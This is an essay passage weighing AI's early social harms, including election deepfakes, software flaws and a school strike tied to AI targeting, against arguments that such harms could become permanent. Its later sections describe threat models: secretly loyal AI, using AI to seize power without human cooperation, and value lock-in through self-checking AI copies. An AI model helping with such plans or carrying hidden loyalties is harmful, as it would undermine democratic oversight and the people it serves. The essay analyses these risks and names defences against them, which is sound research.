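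A modest effect of AI would be hard to see in these figures. If people had turned every hour that AI saved them into extra output, AI would have raised productivity by about 2.2% between ChatGPT's release and mid-2026, or roughly 0.6 percentage points a year. Growth varies by more than that for other reasons. It averaged 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, for example, and has averaged 2.3% since.

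Over the latest year, productivity rose by 2.4% but hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by only 0.7%. The equivalent gap during Engels' pause averaged less than half a percentage point a year by Allen's figures, but it lasted sixty years. One year of data is far too little to show that such a pause has begun. Part of the recent gap may arise because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what firms produced, the same problem that Allen and Crafts disagreed about.

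### Elections

Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterms, according to a count reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90% of the ads. The total was more than 3,000 times that of 2024, mostly because spending in 2024 was so low, at most about $62,000.

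Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70% did not disclose the use of AI. Many of the ads used AI as a cheap substitute for stock footage. Others were deceptive, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

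It is too soon for a good estimate of how many votes these ads changed. Earlier research suggests that the number was small. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in American general elections. Those experiments tested ordinary persuasion, both honest and dishonest, and a convincing fake recording might have more effect.

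Conversations with chatbots may be more persuasive than ads. In an experiment before the 2024 presidential election, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the candidates with an AI model that argued for one of them. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect researchers had measured for video ads in earlier elections. But the participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, which most voters would avoid, and a four-point change in how someone rates a candidate seldom changes their vote.

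Fakes could cause further harm if they let politicians dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this on more than 15,000 Americans. Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians keep support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it. They ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a realistic fake video in minutes, so video may no longer offer the same protection.

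### The backlash

Wooldridge predicts in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (2026) that there will be rebellions larger than any before unless governments handle the changes AI brings well. Local opponents blocked or delayed 48 American data-centre projects in 2025, together worth $156 billion. One poll found that 66% of voters were afraid of AI. In another, 40% of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28% two years earlier. That fear grew while payroll records showed no general loss of jobs, so it probably reflects what people expect or have read more than what has happened to them.

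Violence has been rare. A crowd burned a driverless car in San Francisco in February 2024, and people burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. In April 2026 someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing such projects. Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

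Most of the opposition works through planning meetings and elections, which the Luddites and the Swing rioters could not use. Politicians from Bernie Sanders on the left to Josh Hawley on the right now call for tighter rules. In the model of repair and feedback, this pressure could speed up repair, but only if it produces help for the people AI harms. Stopping a data centre may save a town's water, but it does not help a graduate who cannot find a first job.

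### Software flaws

By mid-November 2026, security researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Even a steady share implies that the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. If AI had mostly uncovered obscure flaws of no use to criminals, the share should have fallen by half.

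Nearly all of these flaws were already in the software, and finding them is the first step in repairing them. But a flaw becomes more dangerous when people learn of it before anyone has fixed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a VulnCheck review of a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Large companies can move faster, and Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026.

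This harm could fade if the surge is a one-time clean-up of old mistakes, because existing software contains a limited number of them. It could continue if programmers use AI to write new code faster than anyone can check it. The 2026 figures cannot show which is happening, because they count flaws by the date they were recorded, not the date the code was written.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

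Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

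Old information can cause such a mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after officials relied on outdated maps and databases. But AI may have increased the number of targets. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to check a target against recent photographs. Checking 50 targets a day would take about six analysts working eight-hour shifts, while checking 1,000 would take 125. If the military had only 30 analysts, most of the 1,000 targets would go unchecked, even if the software made no more errors than people do.

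The children's deaths are permanent. Whether similar strikes become more common depends partly on whether armies take the time to check their targets, and an army that fears a faster enemy has a reason not to. The Pentagon's investigation could show where the checks failed, but other governments and the public cannot learn from its findings while they remain secret.

### How quickly governments responded

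The main official responses came between 11 months and four years after ChatGPT's release:

| Response | Date | Delay after ChatGPT | Whether it binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI safety | October 2023 | 11 months | It required some developers to report safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's law on the most advanced AI | In force January 2026 | 37 months | Yes, large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
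| EU powers to enforce its AI Act on general-purpose models | August 2026 | 44 months | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | 46 months | No, it is voluntary |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | 47 months | No, and it sets no deadlines |
| UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework | November 2026 | Almost 48 months | No, it asks governments to agree on one within a year |

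The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but it couldn't fine the makers of general-purpose models until more than five years later. The Commission can now also test models and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

Under the White House Accord, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The companies could therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

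These delays are short by historical standards. British children worked in cotton mills for 62 years before Parliament sent inspectors. But mills in 1833 did much the same work as mills in 1771, whereas AI has changed greatly in four years. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that pace, it would have grown about a thousandfold between the start of 2024 and when the EU gained its enforcement powers. Such rapid change supports Harari's fear that correction will be too slow, although a law like the EU's also applies to later models without a new vote.

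The responses also match the measured harms poorly. The EU's act exempts military systems, so it would not have covered Maven even if Europe had been using it. More than twenty American states have passed laws on faked political videos, but in 2025 a federal judge struck down California's for violating free speech. None of the measures in the table helps young people who cannot find a first job. American unemployment insurance seldom helps them either, because it usually covers only people who have lost a job.

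## Arguments that AI's early harms could become permanent, and the replies

Governments could still repair most of the harm AI has done so far, apart from the deaths. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers think governments may eventually lose that ability. Small harms could gradually weaken the institutions that repair them, or people could lose the bargaining power that made governments listen to them. A small group could also use AI to take power and keep it.

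### Small harms that add up

Existential risks are risks of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. The philosopher Toby Ord expects such a catastrophe to be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause one without a decisive moment. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken governments, markets and people's trust in one another. A modest shock then sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and society collapses permanently.

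Kasirzadeh's main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Researchers usually treat these as social problems, separate from existential ones. In 2023, for example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's social harms, because hers were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing ordinary harms also makes a collapse less likely.

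The simple model of repair and feedback, in which repair stops once total harm passes 100 units, shows how this could work. A society already carrying 20 units of harm can absorb a shock of up to 80, while one carrying 70 can absorb only 30. Suppose both societies face the same shocks, with those larger than 80 coming once in 200 years on average and those larger than 30 once in 20 years. The chance of passing the threshold within fifty years is then 22% for the first society and 92% for the second.

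Nobody knows where such a threshold lies for a real society. Kasirzadeh leaves that question to other researchers, so a government cannot yet use her hypothesis to judge whether it is closer to 20 or to 70. There is also little evidence that AI's early harms make one another worse.

The weakest step is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Germany recovered after 1648 and Japan after 1945, partly because neighbouring countries still had working governments, trade and skilled people. A permanent collapse would have to reach nearly every country at once, or destroy something survivors could not rebuild.

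### When states no longer need their people

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower route, which they call gradual disempowerment. People lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. No AI system has to rebel, and each step can seem sensible to the people who take it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms and states have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
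2. AI will learn to do most of this work better or more cheaply, and competition will push firms and states to use it.
3. Firms and states will then have less reason to serve people, even if elections and laws stay the same on paper.
4. Each loss of influence makes it harder for people to defend the influence they still have.
5. People could therefore lose control of their societies for good.

The first premise fits the history of reform, in which ruling classes shared power partly because they feared people they depended on. It also fits public finances today. Income and payroll taxes on individuals make up more than four-fifths of US government revenue, and most of that comes from people's pay. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, politicians would have more reason to please those companies than voters.

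Suppose a large company replaces most of its staff with AI. The workers lose their income and can no longer threaten to strike. The state collects less tax from them and more from the company, so it weakens labour law to suit the company. The weaker law lets other companies replace their staff too. Meanwhile, people get more of their news, entertainment and advice from AI systems that the company or the state can adjust, which makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong. In the model, these changes increase feedback and reduce repair.

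The second premise remains a forecast, because most employers still need their staff almost as much as before. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of the third, because their governments need little tax from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that such countries tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

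The treatment of pensioners is another reason to doubt that people need economic power to be treated well. Rich countries on average spend more on public pensions than on education, although most pensioners have stopped working. Pensioners vote, and politicians fear losing their votes.

These examples suggest that institutions can outlive the needs that helped create them, but neither fully tests this. Norway's government still needs Norwegians as nurses, engineers and soldiers. Pensioners are a minority in a society that depends on other people's work, and any soldier ordered to stop them from voting would probably have parents among them.

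### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both scenarios leave out most of what people would do in response. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the harm worse, but hardly any that slows it down. In their scenarios, societies drift towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas the Luddites and the Swing rioters fought back against much less powerful machines. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled and better able to organize than the Luddites and Swing rioters were.

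Countries would also take different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose power in the same way, which a "global and permanent" disempowerment would require.

Jedlička adds that fear of very powerful AI could change society before such AI exists. If enough people believe the warnings, they may force governments to restrict the technology, and the warnings will then not come true. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", after the technological singularity, the point at which AI progress is supposed to escape human control.

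This is a good reason to doubt any single forecast, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the people it was aimed at. People whose jobs depend on AI might also defend it against those who have lost their jobs, which could divide the public. Kulveit and colleagues did consider revolution but expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent it.

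Hollywood's screenwriters, whom Jedlička mentions, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They won these limits because the studios couldn't make new series without them. If AI could have written those series equally well, the strike would have cost the studios very little. The strike is evidence that people will resist, but also that their resistance depends on the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove. Resistance is more likely to work while employers and armies still need people.

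### The cost of stopping

The ability to stop using a technology is valuable only if stopping remains affordable. *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Tooze, 2026) shares press coverage of an estimate by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in data centres and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of American output a year. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion over about four years, or roughly 0.25% of output a year. Cancelling it would hardly have affected the stock market, whereas a sudden halt to AI investment could cause a recession. Politicians therefore have a strong reason to let AI investment continue.

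Heavy investment can still stop. British investment in railways reached about 7% of national income in 1847, and then railway shares crashed and building slowed sharply. The economy recovered within a few years, the trains kept running, and people became more dependent on them. A crash in AI shares might similarly stop companies building data centres without making anyone stop using AI.

Competition could make AI harder to give up than past investment in it does. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a future AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. A firm that kept human managers in charge would be slower than rivals that did not, and lose customers to them. Even owners who wanted to keep human control would feel forced to give it up.

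Growiec and Prettner expect this loss of control to be irreversible because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's. If the computing power available to AI grew by 25% a year, in line with the historical trend they use, and human abilities grew by 2%, an AI that started equal to people would have a 58-fold advantage after twenty years. That gap would make it harder for people to take back control, but not necessarily impossible. A government that still controlled the power supply could switch off a data centre however capable the AI inside it was.

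Governments can also remove the competitive pressure by binding every firm at once. Mill owners competed by employing young children until Parliament banned it for all of them. A law could likewise require a person to approve certain decisions, such as dismissals or loans. Binding every country is much harder because countries have no common parliament. Growiec and Prettner think the pressure to hand decisions to AI may be strongest in the armed forces, where a slower decision could mean defeat.

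### Seizing power with AI

Dictators have always needed help from people who could refuse to give it. In August 1991 hardline Soviet officials tried to take over the government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group that controlled those systems would no longer have to persuade thousands of people to join it.

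Some researchers describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials who might refuse illegal orders with AI systems that obey only him or her. A developer could secretly train AI to be loyal to one person, and the army could then buy it without noticing that loyalty. A company or government could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup or break into other people's weapons systems.

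Suppose, as an invented example, that a coup needs 100 people, each with a 2% chance of refusing and exposing the plot. The chance that nobody does is about 13%. If AI replaced all but five of them, that chance would rise to about 90%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. In reality one refusal often leads to more, but the plotters would still be safer with fewer people to persuade.

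The human safeguard is already weak in many countries. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Hardly any successful coups were in rich, long-established democracies, where AI would therefore also have to overcome other protections, including courts, regional governments and the expectation that nobody will obey an illegal government.

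Plotters would also face rivals with AI of their own, since several companies build systems of similar ability. An army would need years to put AI in charge of enough weapons, and legislators could use that time to write rules for military AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for secret loyalties and making sure no one person controls the most capable systems.

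Such safeguards are easier to introduce before anyone needs them. The Weimar government put German radio under central control for its own purposes, and Hitler inherited it a few months later. A democratic government that builds an AI-controlled police force could likewise leave it to an undemocratic successor.

### Rule without end

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AI could make a harm permanent through value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future for an extremely long time. Until now, taking power has not been enough to do this, because dictatorships have always ended. China's first emperor hoped his dynasty would last ten thousand generations, but it fell after fifteen years. The Han dynasty later made Confucianism the official philosophy, and it kept that position for much of the next two thousand years. Confucianism lasted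 that long on paper and in people's memories, and MacAskill fears that a government could use software to preserve its values for even longer.

In a 2022 paper on lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out how such a government might survive if AI could do everything the human mind can do. The AI's owners could store exact copies of its original goals in many places, so that no accident would destroy them all, and use earlier versions of the AI to check that later ones still followed those goals. A state run this way could last for millions of years or more, if nothing outside it was strong enough to interfere.

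| What has ended past regimes | What AI could change | What the rulers would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler died | AI does not age, and its owners can copy it | Goals that still make sense in new situations |
| Officials drifted away from the founders' aims | Earlier versions of the AI could check later ones | A reliable way to give AI goals in the first place |
| Citizens or soldiers revolted | AI could police the population | Control over the AI police |
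| Another country defeated the regime | AI could help one country dominate the others | World power, or a lasting agreement with every rival |

The last row is the hardest to satisfy. A regime that controlled only one country could still fall behind the others, as the Soviet Union did. The second row assumes a reliable way to give AI goals, but current methods are imperfect. If they stay imperfect, a dictator could not be sure of locking in the intended values, although the AI might lock in others.

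Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such a state would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. Unlike the harms in the other arguments, a regime of this kind would actively work to prevent any recovery, whereas Kasirzadeh has to explain why nobody would rebuild after a collapse. Even a small chance of such a regime would therefore matter a great deal.

A lasting set of values could come from a well-meaning government as well as from a dictator. Such a government might want to make the ban on slavery permanent, for example. MacAskill worries that the present generation, like every earlier one, probably holds some values that later generations will consider terrible. If it made all its values permanent, it would make those mistakes permanent too.

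### Whether speed makes the harm worse

Gabe and Shimi (2026), who write for the newsletter Cognition Café, argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that societies are losing their ability to cope with new technologies of any kind. Destroying things is easier than building them, they say, so people find the harmful uses of every new technology first, which causes a shock. Laws, treaties and customs used to absorb these shocks. But technology now changes faster, and these institutions have become weaker and more rigid, so each new shock arrives before society has dealt with the last.

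Their main example of successful absorption is nuclear technology. It was first used in bombs, about a decade before it supplied civilian electricity, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is less reassuring because the world avoided nuclear war partly through luck, as Petrov's false alarm showed.

The first premise, that harmful uses come first, is too broad, because vaccines and refrigeration did good from the start. Gabe and Shimi also offer more evidence that technology has sped up than that institutions have weakened. But faster technology could be dangerous even if institutions were as strong as ever.

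The model shows why. Suppose a new technology brings shocks that total 200 units of harm, with a repair rate of 10% a year, feedback of 5%, and no repair once harm passes 100 units. The last column is the sum of each year's harm until the harm has faded.

| Shocks arrive over | New harm each year | Highest level of harm | Total harm over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2 | 40 | 4,000 |
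| 40 years | 5 | 87 | 4,000 |
| 20 years | 10 | Passes 100 in year 14 | No limit |

In this model, a faster transition concentrates the same total harm into fewer years, which is disastrous above the threshold but otherwise makes no difference.

There is a serious argument for a faster transition, however. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, Manheim suggests that AI's bad period could be far shorter than industrialization's, perhaps a single terrible year. If AI brought cures and higher incomes sooner, it would save people who would have died during a slower transition. In the model, that would mean a higher repair rate. The world might also spend less time exposed to dangers such as engineered diseases before it learned to prevent them.

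If the transition carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be 39% over fifty years but only 5% over five. But if going ten times faster also raised the yearly risk to 10%, the five-year transition would carry a total risk of 41%, slightly more than the slow one. The argument for speed therefore works only if the yearly risk grows by a smaller factor than the speed, and nobody has measured whether it does. Manheim points out that even a short transition could include a nuclear war or a biological attack.

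People's caution provides some protection, because a technology cannot spread faster than people adopt it. A hospital that does not trust an AI system can wait until it has seen the system work elsewhere. But caution does not protect people from the choices of others. Handloom weavers, for example, could not stop mill owners from using power looms.

### Slow adoption and stronger states

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is out of control and predict that its largest effects will take decades. They distinguish three stages, in which researchers invent new AI methods, developers build useful products, and people decide to adopt them. Each stage can move only so fast, so a sudden jump in what AI can do need not cause a sudden change in society. Electricity followed this pattern.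 Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not drive most American factory machinery until about 1920.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure. It warns that drastic measures aimed at superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. For example, a rule that let only a few companies build advanced AI might keep it away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power in those companies.

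By late 2026 the evidence on their forecast was mixed. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring. AI also saves only a small share of working hours, and there have been no widespread job losses, which fits their view. But AI's abilities have improved extremely quickly, and people already find software flaws much faster than they can fix them.

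This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since they expected adoption to lag behind invention, but less than two years of data cannot confirm a forecast about decades either. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes tests that could settle the matter earlier. AI would resemble past technologies if labour markets, schools and the law adapted to it within years, but not if it overwhelmed them within months or could improve itself without human oversight. Growiec and Prettner similarly argue that gradual change becomes a poor guide once AI also does research, because better AI could then help produce the next improvement.

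Another reason for optimism is that governments have far more money and experience than they did in 1830. In 1900 even the most generous European states spent less than 2% of national income on pensions, health and poor relief. Rich countries now spend about 20% on average. Economists also know more about how to limit a slump. American unemployment stayed above 14% from 1931 to 1940, but after reaching nearly 15% in April 2020 it fell below 4% within two years. The recovery was faster partly because many workers were only waiting for their old employers to reopen, and people replaced by AI could not count on getting their old jobs back.

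Money and knowledge help only if governments use them. The United States was one of the richest countries in history when Chinese imports closed factories there, but government payments replaced little of the income lost in the affected areas. Governments also fund such help largely by taxing work. If gradual disempowerment happened, they would lose that revenue, and voters might lose the power to demand help, just as more people needed it. Past welfare spending is therefore good evidence that rich democracies can cope with moderate job losses, but weaker evidence that they could cope with losing most jobs.

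Countries that industrialized late could copy solutions from earlier ones. Germany and Sweden, for instance, could study Britain's factory inspectors before appointing their own. AI has reached most countries at almost the same time, so governments have fewer examples to follow. The differences between countries that Jedlička describes may still help. If one country adopts AI cautiously and another quickly, both can learn from the results, as long as the mistakes stay within one country's borders.

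### What historical comparisons can show

Most of these replies depend on the belief that AI will resemble earlier technologies. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) questions how people use such comparisons, observing that those frightened by the present tend to choose stories from the past that ended well. They compare today's politicians with fascists, who lost the war, or the AI race with the nuclear arms race, which the world survived. They seldom mention the ending, but it still comforts them, and they may overlook what is new about their own situation.

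Makrehchi's paper lists seven great changes, from writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually learned to govern every one of them. One of the seven is the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492, which Makrehchi writes that changing states and markets absorbed. That exchange looks manageable only from the point of view of the societies that survived it. Disease, war and enslavement killed perhaps 90% of the people of the Americas within about a century, and the Aztec and Inca states disappeared for good.

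Tooze's objection applies equally to frightening comparisons. Someone who compares AI with the European conquest of the Americas has also chosen a story whose ending is known, and AI may turn out nothing like it. Manheim makes the related point that nobody knows which group of past events AI belongs to. It could be another technology like steam power, or the arrival of a more intelligent species. There are few examples of the first and hardly any of the second, so a forecast depends mostly on which group the forecaster picks.

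But historical comparisons can be useful even when they don't predict the outcome. The Swing riots are no basis for predicting whether AI will cause a revolt, but labourers were more likely to riot where they had no other work nearby, and researchers can check whether the same is true of people who lose their jobs to AI. Comparisons are also one of the few ways to find out what is new. Tooze noticed how much the economy now depends on AI investment by comparing that investment with the Manhattan Project.
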